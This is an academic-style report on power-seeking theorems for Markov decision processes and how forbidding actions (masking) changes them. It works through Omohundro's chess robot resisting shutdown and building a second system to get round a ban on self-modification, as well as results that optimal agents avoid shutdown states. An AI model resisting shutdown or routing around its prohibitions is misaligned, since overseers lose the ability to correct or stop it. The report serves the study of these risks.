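# Power-seeking theorems for agents bound by side constraints

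## Background: goals, side constraints and the claim that agents seek power

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what a perfectly competent agent would do when its surroundings are known but its goal is not. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the central ones. It proves that in many decision problems, including many where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The agents in these theorems have only a goal, and they take whichever available action serves it best.

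People do not usually reason like that, and on many moral views they should not. Some acts are forbidden whatever they would achieve, and a decent person pursues her goals with the acts that are left. Philosophers call such a prohibition a side constraint. The published theorems do not directly address whether an agent that keeps to side constraints would still have reason to gain power, but much of the answer follows from the theorems' definitions.

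### The instrumental convergence thesis

The claim that capable agents seek power began as an informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure. It has reason to improve its algorithms, because better algorithms improve every later game, and to keep its goal intact, because a future version with a different goal would pursue that instead. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help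 with almost any goal.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the part about shutdown to a conditional: if the agent's goal is to play good chess, and being shut down means playing no chess, then the agent should try to prevent shutdown. The argument depends only on the agent's goal and how shutdown would affect it, so it applies even if the agent doesn't fear death or want to dominate anyone.

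The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it values for what it leads to. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner tug that willpower might sometimes resist. For example, filing a tax return serves many human goals, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to do it.

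Bostrom also qualified the thesis by noting that an agent may not find more resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to acquire them or is surrounded by competitors of similar strength. He added that the thesis lets us expect an agent to pursue the convergent goals, but not foresee the specific actions it will use. This matters a good deal for constrained agents, because prohibitions normally apply to specific actions. Someone who writes a list of forbidden acts may foresee the agent's goals and still leave out the act it uses to achieve them.

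Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that power plays little explicit role in either founding paper and that later researchers gave it prominence. Power is a convenient focus because most of the proposed convergent goals fit under it. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals as long as it exists, and none afterwards. Resources, information and better reasoning all increase what it can bring about. Keeping its goals unchanged fits less well, because an agent whose goals have changed may be just as capable as before. Tarsney still thinks one could argue that every plausible convergent goal is either a form of power or contributes to it.

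Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money counts as power because it helps with so many of them, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder for her to reach. This definition makes it nearly a truism that power is useful, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, calls it useful "almost by definition". The claim open to dispute is that, in a particular situation, the action that brings more power is the best one for most goals. Tarsney sees some truth in this claim but doubts that it predicts much, since an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals.

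The thesis can hold for most goals but not for all. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent whose goal is to do nothing, for which money and foresight are of little use. The thesis is therefore about the proportion of goals, which requires some way of counting them. Tarsney imagines a goal drawn at random by someone with no information about the agent. Such a person has no reason to think that the agent prefers one outcome to another, so any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes.

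Bales and colleagues report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will shape the goals of actual systems, so these goals may not be typical of goals in general. If he is right, the thesis could be true and still be a poor basis for predicting how the machines people build will behave. The objection does not affect the mathematical claim about most goals, which is the first claim to settle for constrained agents.

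### The Markov decision process

Counting goals requires a model that lists everything the agent could do and everything it could want. Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behavior in response to reward. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state and depend only on the current state and action.

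A simplified version of the chess robot has three states. At Board the robot is playing chess, at Dock it is idle with its power on, and at Off it has shut down. From Board or Dock it can move to either of the other states or stay where it is. From Off, every action leaves it at Off. A state that the agent can never leave is called an end state. The transitions in this example are certain, but transitions can also be random. If the robot had unreliable legs, walking from Board to Dock might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave it at Board.

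A reward function represents the agent's final goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent collects as reward at every step it spends there. For a robot that cares only about chess, Board has reward 1 and the other two states have reward 0. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, for instance "at Board, keep playing". An optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other, and Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to formally model highly intelligent agents.

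How much a policy collects depends on how the agent weighs the present against the future. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ to the power *t* of its face value. At γ = 0.9, a unit of reward next step is worth 0.9 and a unit twenty steps away about 0.12. Adding up the discounted time that a policy spends in each state gives its visit distribution. For three policies that begin at Board, with γ = 0.9, the figures are these:

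| Policy | Time at Board | Time at Dock | Time at Off | Average chess reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate between Board and Dock | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Switch off at once | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The times in each row add up to 10 because every policy has the same total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ). A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the time spent in the state multiplied by its reward. With reward only at Board, playing forever has a value of 10 and switching off has a value of 1, which illustrates Omohundro's argument numerically.

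The visit distributions don't depend on the chess goal, so the same table works for other goals. If the single unit of reward is at Dock instead, the best policy is to walk to Dock and stay there. If it is at Off, the best policy is to switch off at once, for a value of 9. The best policy therefore keeps the robot running for two of these three goals and shuts it down for the other. The theorems replace this crude count with POWER and orbits. POWER measures how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. Orbits are families of reward functions that differ only in which state gets which reward.

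The last column of the table shows another way to score a policy, by its average reward per step in the long run. An agent that maximizes this average could spend a thousand steps on preparations and, if it then settled in the right place, do exactly as well as an agent that had gone there directly. Turner and colleagues reach this case by letting the discount rate approach 1. They prove that optimal policies for average reward tend to head toward larger sets of possible end states, which the structure of the running example below illustrates.

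### Constraints on acts and goals about acts

A Markov decision process does not mark any action as wrong. The idea of an agent that pursues a goal but refuses certain means comes from moral philosophy, and its best-known statement is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick observed that a person can treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize the total number of violations. She can also treat it as a side constraint, a prohibition on her own acts that limits how she pursues her goals but is not itself a goal.

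Goals and side constraints can require different actions, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. W is about to kill X, Y and Z. A can prevent this, but only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. If A's goal is to minimize killings, A should kill B, since one killing is fewer than three. If A is under a side constraint against killing, A may not kill B, and three people die. W, not A, has then broken the constraint three times. A also does not face conflicting duties. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy 33*, make this point about a sheriff in a similar position: Nozick forbids him to kill but does not require him to prevent killings by others, so he always has a way to comply.

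Many readers have found the verdict paradoxical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to two assumptions, that killing is wrong because its results are bad and that the badness of several killings adds up. Nozick rejects the view behind these assumptions. He argues that each person has only one life and that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

The distinction matters to the theory of power-seeking even before any mathematics. An agent with the goal of minimizing killings is a maximizer, so Omohundro's conditional applies to it as it does to the chess robot. It can't prevent killings once it is off, and it could prevent more if it had more influence. A constraint that covers only the agent's own present acts (one form of what philosophers call an agent-relative constraint) doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to stay on or gain influence, because an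 agent that is off kills nobody.

Nozick also described an agent with both a goal and constraints as choosing, among the acts that violate no constraint, the one that best serves its goal. This rule carries over almost unchanged to a Markov decision process. We remove the forbidden actions from each state, then find the policy that collects the most reward using the actions that remain. The reward function does not change, so the chess robot has the same goal with constraints as without them.

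One might try to get the same result with a goal alone, by giving one's own violations infinite negative weight so that no gain elsewhere could make up for them. Nozick thought this was a gimmick that a careful definition of a goal-based view should exclude. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave some technology undeveloped, either because one of its final values requires it to abstain or because it has bound itself by a commitment. The commitment is closer to a side constraint, since it can hold even when breaking it would serve the agent's other aims.

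### The running example and the question

In a small example decision problem, an agent begins at a start state and chooses one of three actions: Stop, Modest or Expand. Each action takes it to a different junction, and one more step takes it to an end state.

| Action at the start | Exits from the junction | What the action might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 end state | Accepting shutdown |
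| Modest | 2 end states | Carrying on with present means |
| Expand | 6 end states | Acquiring resources or influence first |

The model has nine end states, and no two actions share one. Every transition is certain. The names in the right-hand column are memory aids, because the model contains no resources or influence, only states with different numbers of options. The end states beyond Expand are better or worse than the one beyond Stop only according to some reward function, which may assign its highest value to any of the nine. Expand gives the agent more power in the sense that it leaves more end states to choose from.

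A prohibition removes arrows from this picture, either the one marked Expand at the start or one or more of the six exits beyond it. Both kinds of prohibition restrict expansion, but only the first prevents an agent at the start state from expanding.

Suppose the agent can choose only permitted actions, so it never violates a prohibition. Do most goals still favor gaining power? If so, how does the agent gain it?

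This report assumes an agent that reliably obeys its constraints. The agent never breaks a prohibition by mistake or because the stakes are enormous, although Nozick left open whether constraints give way to avert a moral catastrophe. Whether anyone could build such an agent is a separate and perhaps harder problem. Omohundro was pessimistic about it in his talk, predicting that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve.

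Part of Omohundro's worry remains even if an agent obeys its constraints. His chess robot breaks into other machines and steals resources. If both are forbidden, the robot may still be able to earn money and rent the machines. Omohundro also imagined designers who give a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and he suggested that it might respond by building a second system to run the improved computations for it. The original system would end up more capable without ever changing its own code. In these cases, the incentive is the advantage that gaining power has for most goals, and a channel is a particular course of action by which an agent gains it. Forbidding the robot to steal closes a channel, but the incentive may remain.

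## What the theorems prove when nothing is forbidden

When every action is permitted and only the long run counts, the best first action in the running example depends on which of the nine end states has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues generalize this comparison. They describe what an agent can do from a state as a set of options, then ask when one set is a relabeled part of another.

### Options as visit distributions

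An option, in this sense, is a visit distribution that the agent can bring about. For a policy π that begins in state *s*, the visit distribution is

f(γ) = Σ γ^t · (the probability of being in each state at step *t*), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

F(*s*) is the set of visit distributions available from *s*. A policy with visit distribution f has value f(γ) · **r**, its discounted sum of rewards, where **r** lists the reward of each state. The optimal value, V\*(*s*, γ), is the maximum of f(γ) · **r** over all f in F(*s*).

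The chess robot has five visit distributions from Board and one from Off. From Board, it can play forever, go to Dock and stay there, alternate between Board and Dock, pass through Dock on its way to Off, or switch off at once.

Some of these options are never uniquely best. If Board has more reward than Dock, playing forever beats alternating between them. If Dock has more, going to Dock and staying there beats alternating, and if the rewards are equal, all three options tie. Passing through Dock on the way to Off is also never uniquely best, because its value lies between those of staying at Dock and switching off at once. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every other option. F_nd(*s*) is the set of non-dominated options, and from Board it has three members. An agent that ignored all the dominated options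 could still reach the optimal value for any goal, which is why they can often be left out of the theorems.

### POWER

Since power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, a natural first measure of it is the optimal value V\* averaged over many goals. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, this average is E[V\*(*s*, γ)], where the reward function R is drawn from D. Turner and colleagues correct it in three places:

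POWER_D(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(*s*) because the agent collects that reward for starting in *s*, which it can't control. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a total into an average per step. This is needed because the total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and values tend to grow with it. Dividing by γ offsets the extra factor of γ that every remaining reward carries because it arrives at least one step later. With these corrections, POWER is the best average reward per step that the agent can secure from its next state onward, averaged over goals.

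The state Off shows how the corrections work. A robot at Off collects the same reward R at every step, for a value of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the POWER of Off is the expected value of R, which is 1/2. From Board the robot can step to whichever of the three states has the highest reward and stay there, so the POWER of Board is the expected maximum of three such rewards, which is 3/4. No state's POWER can exceed the expected maximum reward over all states, and Board's POWER equals this limit.

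Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high.

They also show that a move has little effect on POWER if the agent can quickly undo it and cares about the distant future. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

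POWER still depends on D. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being at Off, Off has the most POWER of any state. A claim that one state "has more POWER" than another therefore has to cover different choices of D, and orbits provide a way to do this.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

The theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another. A set of visit distributions B contains a copy of a set A if some relabeling of the states turns A into a subset of B. In this relabeling, each state must either swap labels with one other state or keep its own, so that applying the relabeling twice restores the original labels.

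In the running example, swapping the junction beyond Stop with the junction beyond Expand, and Stop's end state with one of Expand's six, turns the single route through Stop into one of the routes through Expand. The options after Expand therefore contain a copy of the options after Stop. The reverse is impossible because Expand has six routes and Stop has only one.

Relabeling can also apply to goals. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that results from reassigning its rewards among the states. For the goal "one unit of reward at Board and nothing elsewhere", the orbit has three members, one for each state of the chess robot's world. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution that results from the same reassignments. A single reward function counts as a distribution with all its probability on that function, so the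 theorems also cover an agent whose goal we know exactly.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting within orbits, which they compare to a vote. Let *g* and *h* be two quantities that depend on D, such as the POWER of two states. Then *g* ≥most *h* means that, for every D under consideration,

(number of members of D's orbit with *g* > *h*) ≥ (number of members with *g* < *h*).

Orbit members for which the two quantities are equal aren't counted. The running example has thirteen states (the start, three junctions and nine end states), so a goal that rewards exactly one state has an orbit of thirteen goals. For an agent that maximizes average reward, Expand is the only best action under six of these goals, Modest under two, and Stop under one. The other four goals reward a state that the agent only passes through, so all three actions tie. Expand therefore beats Stop by six goals to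 one.

This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because a tie satisfies it. Turner and colleagues therefore add to each result a condition under which the reverse statement, ≤most, fails, so that at least one orbit has more members for the claim than against it. It is also stronger in one respect, since the inequality has to hold in every orbit and not just overall. Each member of an orbit counts equally, an assumption that Turner and colleagues acknowledge and critics dispute.

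Suppose state X has less POWER than Y under most goals in an orbit, and Y has less than Z under most of them. It doesn't follow that the three states are in that order under most goals, because the two majorities may not consist of the same goals.

### The swap behind the proofs

The proofs apply the same swap of labels to both the options and the goals. Suppose a reward function gives 9 to the end state beyond Stop, and 4 and 7 to the two end states beyond Modest. In the long run, Stop is better than Modest because it yields 9 rather than at most 7. If we swap the reward of Stop's end state with that of the Modest end state worth 4, Stop leads to 4 and Modest leads to a choice of 9 or 7, so Modest is better.

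The result does not depend on these particular numbers, because a chain of inequalities holds whenever Stop was ahead before the swap:

best after Stop, swapped (4) ≤ best after Modest, original (7) < best after Stop, original (9) ≤ best after Modest, swapped (9)

The middle inequality is the assumption that Stop was ahead. The other two follow from copy containment. After the swap, Stop's only reward is one that Modest had before, so it can't exceed Modest's original best. Modest's rewards now include Stop's old one, so Modest's new best is at least that high.

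Swapping twice restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Each reward function that favors Stop therefore has its own partner that favors Modest, and at least as many reward functions favor Modest as favor Stop. If the highest reward is at the Modest end state that the swap leaves alone, the reward function favors Modest both before and after the swap, so it has no partner that favors Stop. This option outside the copy gives Modest a strict majority. The argument for distributions is the same, with averages in place of single values.

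To be optimal, an action must beat every alternative, not just the one it is being compared with. If the swap also changed what some third action leads to, that action might become better than both. Several of the theorems' conditions rule this out.

### The four results

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues compares the POWER of two states, *s* and *s′*. If F(*s*) contains a copy of F_nd(*s′*), then

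POWER_D(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER_D(*s′*, γ)

for every γ from 0 to 1 and every distribution D with bounded rewards. If F_nd(*s*) also has a member outside the copy of F_nd(*s′*), the reverse fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Board and Off satisfy both conditions. Relabeling turns "stay at Off" into "stay at Board", and the robot at Board has other non-dominated options as well.

Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Write F_a for the options that remain at *s* if the agent takes action *a* there, and F_a′ for those that remain if it takes *a′*. Suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. There are two conclusions, each with its own condition:

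- If the agent can't return to *s* after taking *a′*, then *a* tends to seek more POWER: E[POWER_D(next state after *a*, γ)] ≥most E[POWER_D(next state after *a′*, γ)], for every D with bounded rewards.
- If the agent can get from *s* to the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of these two actions at *s* (or an action with identical effects), then *a* tends to be optimal: P_D(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P_D(*s*, *a′*, γ), for every D. Here P_D(*s*, *a*, γ) is the probability that a reward function drawn from D makes *a* optimal at *s*.

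Both statements hold for every γ from 0 to 1. The reverse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if F_a has a member that is non-dominated at *s* and lies outside the copy.

The proposition bars the agent from returning to *s* after *a′* because it could otherwise take *a* next. The action that supposedly leaves fewer options would then also give access to those that *a* offers. Turner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase at once strictly reduces the robot's later options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do it. The formal tendency to keep options open thus includes ordinary carefulness as well as resistance to shutdown.

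Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate, but it requires the futures that follow two actions to match step for step, which they rarely do. Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry because it considers only long-run average reward, which does not depend on the route an agent takes to the states it keeps visiting. It replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. For the robot that alternates between Board and Dock, each state's share is 1/2. RSD(*s*) is the set of these distributions available from *s*, and RSD_nd(*s*) contains those that are strictly best for some reward function.

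Let D₁ and D₂ be two subsets of RSD(*s*). Suppose D₁ contains a copy of D₂. Suppose also that the distributions in D₁ and D₂ share no states with any other member of RSD_nd(*s*). Then, for every distribution D over reward functions,

P_D(D₁, average) ≥most P_D(D₂, average),

where P_D(D₁, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in D₁. If D₁ has a member of RSD_nd(*s*) outside the copy, the reverse fails. The requirement to share no states keeps the swap from disturbing any third destination.

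Shutdown enters through Corollary 6.14, which concerns states where an agent can remain with certainty. Let *x* and *y* be two such states, both available as permanent destinations from *s*. Writing e_x for the distribution that spends all its time at *x*, the corollary is

P_D(RSD(*s*) without e_x, average) ≥most P_D({e_x}, average).

Policies that maximize average reward tend to end up somewhere other than *x*. If a third such state is available, the reverse does not hold. The corollary applies to any single resting place, including each of the six beyond Expand. A robot that could idle at the center of a room will tend not to settle on that exact spot, though it may well walk across it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

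Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. In one position, going left means immediate death by ghost and a "game over" state that never changes, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most reward functions over the game's states, an agent maximizing average reward does best by not going left. Few of these reward functions resemble the game's own scoring, so the result doesn't depend on the designers rewarding survival.

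### The running example in numbers

We can now apply the results to Stop, Modest and Expand. The figures below are not in the published papers but follow directly from the definitions.

Suppose the agent maximizes average reward, and the rewards of the thirteen states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the nine end states then has a 1/9 chance of having the highest reward among them, and ties have probability zero. An action is optimal exactly when the agent can still reach the best end state after taking it.

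To calculate POWER, suppose the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a junction, the agent can go to the best of the *n* available end states and stay there, so the junction's POWER is the expected maximum of *n* draws. The chance that all *n* draws fall below a number *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the expected maximum is *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Action | End states | Chance that the action is optimal | POWER after the move |
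|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1/9 (0.11) | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Modest | 2 | 2/9 (0.22) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| Expand | 6 | 6/9 (0.67) | 6/7 (0.86) |

The two measures rank the actions in the same order but differ in scale. Expand is six times as likely as Stop to be optimal, but the state it leads to has only about 1.7 times as much POWER. The probability of being optimal grows in proportion to the number of end states, while POWER grows more and more slowly because an agent that already has several chances at a high reward gains little from another. The probabilities in the table hold for any continuous distribution of rewards, but the POWER figures hold only for the uniform distribution.

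When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the rewards among the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. An orbit with one member can't contain a minority of exceptions, so any ≥most result must hold outright for that joint distribution.

Much of Expand's advantage comes from the agent valuing future rewards. As the discount rate approaches 0, the agent considers only the reward at the next state, which is one of the three junctions. Each action is then optimal with probability 1/3. By Proposition 6.9, Expand is at least as likely as Stop to be optimal at any discount rate, but this advantage can disappear if the agent ignores the future.

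### How large the majority is

The original theorems guarantee only that the larger set doesn't lose, which could mean that it is favored in as little as half of an orbit. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would create a stronger incentive than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) answered that it would in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as part of extending the theory more widely to agents that don't choose optimally.

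Their version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death and two kinds of fruit. Take a goal that values death at 10 and the fruits at 5 and 0. Swapping death's value with that of either fruit gives a goal under which eating fruit is best. The full orbit looks like this:

| Death | First fruit | Second fruit | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | First fruit |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Second fruit |
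| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | First fruit |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Second fruit |

Each goal that favors death has two partners that favor survival, and no two goals share a partner, so four goals favor survival and two favor death. More generally, if the larger set contains *n* suitable copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many members of each orbit favor the larger set as favor the smaller.

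In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the toy example that Turner and colleagues used to introduce the theory. From its starting state, the agent can go directly to a terminal state that represents shutdown, or go left or right to regions that together contain three other states where it can remain forever. By the earlier theorem, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of every orbit when the agent maximizes average reward. Shutdown can be swapped with each of the three other states, so at most one goal in four can strictly favor it, which raises the bound to three-quarters. The same reasoning gives at least eight-ninths in the running example, which has eight end states besides the one beyond Stop. For Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

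In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that brings this work together, Turner (2022) writes that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it. In these examples, "more power" means more end states, and their number depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. If the model split shutdown into seven end states instead of one, more settings would favor Stop than Expand.

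### Limits of the results

Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes in which the agent always knows its current state, but in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partly observed processes with infinitely many states.

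The theorems also assume optimal policies, although even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to suboptimal policies, but they give an example in which assuming optimality distorts the measure of power. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In their formal version, the agent has an astronomically large number of actions. If it goes left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, there are three possible outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action that the agent will almost certainly never find. Going right gives more POWER by the standard definition, but an agent that has learned only what it could plausibly discover can bring about more outcomes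 by going left. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually follow.

The theorems also require exact symmetry, which slight randomness can break. Suppose each exit beyond Expand had a 1 percent chance of leading to the wrong end state, while Stop still led to its own with certainty. No relabeling could turn a certain outcome into one with 99 percent probability, so the options after Expand would no longer contain a copy of the option after Stop. The theorems would not apply, although Expand would still be the best action for roughly two-thirds of goals. Turner and colleagues leave such "almost similar" sets to future work.

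"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also leaves open when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. POWER measures what one agent can achieve in a fixed environment, and a robot that keeps a vase intact has more of it without taking any from others. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm other agents.

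Finally, optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, because an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues show this with an example in an appendix, where an agent chooses between going north and going north-east. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

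A simple layout reproduces these figures. Going north takes the agent to a camp, where it can stay forever or walk on to a crossroads. Going north-east takes it straight to the crossroads, from which it can reach two end states but can't return to the camp. The agent can settle in three places from the camp but only two from the crossroads, so the camp has more POWER. But for two out of three goals, the best place to settle is beyond the crossroads, and going through the camp wastes a step.

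Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value over goals, while the chance of being optimal behaves more like a median. North is better for only a minority of goals, but it is much better for those, because the direct path to the crossroads loses the camp for good, while the path through the camp reaches the crossroads only one step later.

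The detour arises because the two paths share some long-run outcomes. When two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends to be optimal for average reward and to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues call this a fork in the road and think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The choice between Stop, Modest and Expand is a fork, since no two of these actions share an end state and the agent can't go back.

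## Removing forbidden actions from the agent's choices

We apply Nozick's rule in a Markov decision process by deleting the forbidden actions from each state before looking for the optimal policy. Reinforcement learning researchers call this action masking. We call the resulting Markov decision process the restricted process.

Nobody appears to have published the power-seeking theorems for restricted processes. Thorstad's critical review of the published theorems, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), mentions none for agents with forbidden actions. He writes that most of the theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, and that a 2015 result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares is an exception. The arguments and figures below are therefore derived from published definitions, except where an author is named.

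### How a mask works

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, contrasts masking, which lets the agent choose only from actions already verified as safe, with methods that modify an unsafe action after the agent proposes it. A mask can be stricter than the constraint it enforces, because it also excludes safe actions that haven't been verified. The survey warns that if the checking procedure can efficiently verify only one or a few actions, the agent can't explore enough alternatives to learn which is best.

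A mask applies at every step, so good behavior at one time can't make up for a violation at another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) shows how a total can hide violations, using an agent whose cost is −1 in odd-numbered episodes and +1 in even-numbered ones, where a positive cost is a violation. After 100 episodes the costs add up to zero, yet the agent has violated the constraint in half of them.

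Designers can apply a mask only if they know which actions belong in it. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies cases where they don't. In civil engineering, for example, an action might be a change to a building's design, and checking it against the project's constraints could take extensive simulation. The agent in the paper learns the mask by trying actions. Each attempt reveals an exact score that determines whether the action was valid, so an agent that never repeats a known mistake makes only a limited number of them. Wei and colleagues' agent also starts without knowing which actions are safe, and they say it cannot avoid some violations. The power-seeking theorems leave out violations made while learning which actions are forbidden, because an optimal policy already takes account of everything in the process, including the mask.

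### The restricted process

Let C(*s*) be the set of permitted actions at state *s*, and suppose it is never empty. Restricting the agent to these actions leaves the states, the rewards, and each permitted action's transition probabilities unchanged. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, so the restricted process is a Markov decision process.

Turner and colleagues define a policy as a choice from the same list of actions in every state, which is a small technical obstacle because the permitted actions differ from state to state. Reboul and colleagues note that the classical theory can handle varying action sets, though the notation becomes more cumbersome. We can also keep the single list by making each forbidden action a duplicate of some permitted action in the same state. For example, if the chess robot may not switch itself off at Board, the "switch off"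 command there now has the same effect as "keep playing". Duplicates add no new visit distributions, so the theorems apply unchanged to the restricted process.

The argument holds only if every state has at least one permitted action, which Wei and colleagues also assume for their problem. An agent that reaches a dead end, where every action is forbidden, cannot comply, and avoiding dead ends can itself be a reason to gain power.

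The theorems still hold after forbidden actions are removed, but their conditions may no longer be met. F_C(*s*) denotes the visit distributions that the agent can bring about from *s* using only permitted actions. If Proposition 6.9's conditions on the routes between states held before the removal, they still hold afterwards, because deleting actions never creates a new route. However, the requirement that one set of options contain a copy of the other may fail, because a prohibition may delete options that made up the copy.

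Masking can also make a dominated option non-dominated. Suppose a rule forbids the chess robot from staying at Board, so that after each step of play it must go to Dock or Off. Alternating between Board and Dock was dominated before the rule, but it is now the best way to pursue the chess goal. At γ = 0.9, its value is 5.26, while every other permitted policy from Board has a value of 1. We therefore can't find the restricted process's non-dominated options just by removing the forbidden ones from the original list of non-dominated options.

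This affects Theorem 6.13, which compares sets of long-run outcomes and requires them to share no states with any other non-dominated outcome. Before the ban, the theorem covers a comparison between Dock and Off, and in the long run each is best with probability 1/3 when the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. After the ban, alternating is non-dominated and shares Dock with the option of staying there, so the condition fails. The conclusion fails too. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the long-run probabilities of being best are:

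- 4/12 for staying at Dock
- 3/12 for alternating between Board and Dock
- 5/12 for Off

Off is now more likely to be best than Dock. Corollary 6.14 still applies because it compares Off with all the alternatives together, and one of them is best for 7/12 of goals. Off is best for the other 5/12, up from one-third originally.

### Masking never raises POWER

Masking can't give an agent more POWER in any state. Every policy in the restricted process was already available in the original one, so F_C(*s*) is a subset of F(*s*). For every list of rewards **r**,

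max of f(γ) · **r** over F_C(*s*) ≤ max of f(γ) · **r** over F(*s*).

Subtracting R(*s*) from both sides, averaging over D and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ all preserve the inequality, so POWER in the restricted process is at most POWER in the original.

Turner reverses this step in an appendix to his dissertation. To show that a state has less than the greatest possible POWER, he adds a deterministic transition from it to a state that the agent could not previously reach in one step and then stay in. When the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the added options strictly raise POWER, deleting a non-dominated option strictly lowers it, and deleting only dominated options leaves it unchanged.

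Turner also proves that, with rewards of this kind, no state's POWER can be less than the average reward, and that a state has exactly that much only if a single visit distribution is available from it. Off is such a state, so prohibitions cannot reduce its POWER. They can reduce the POWER of states where the robot is still on, so masking can only narrow the gap between being on and being off.

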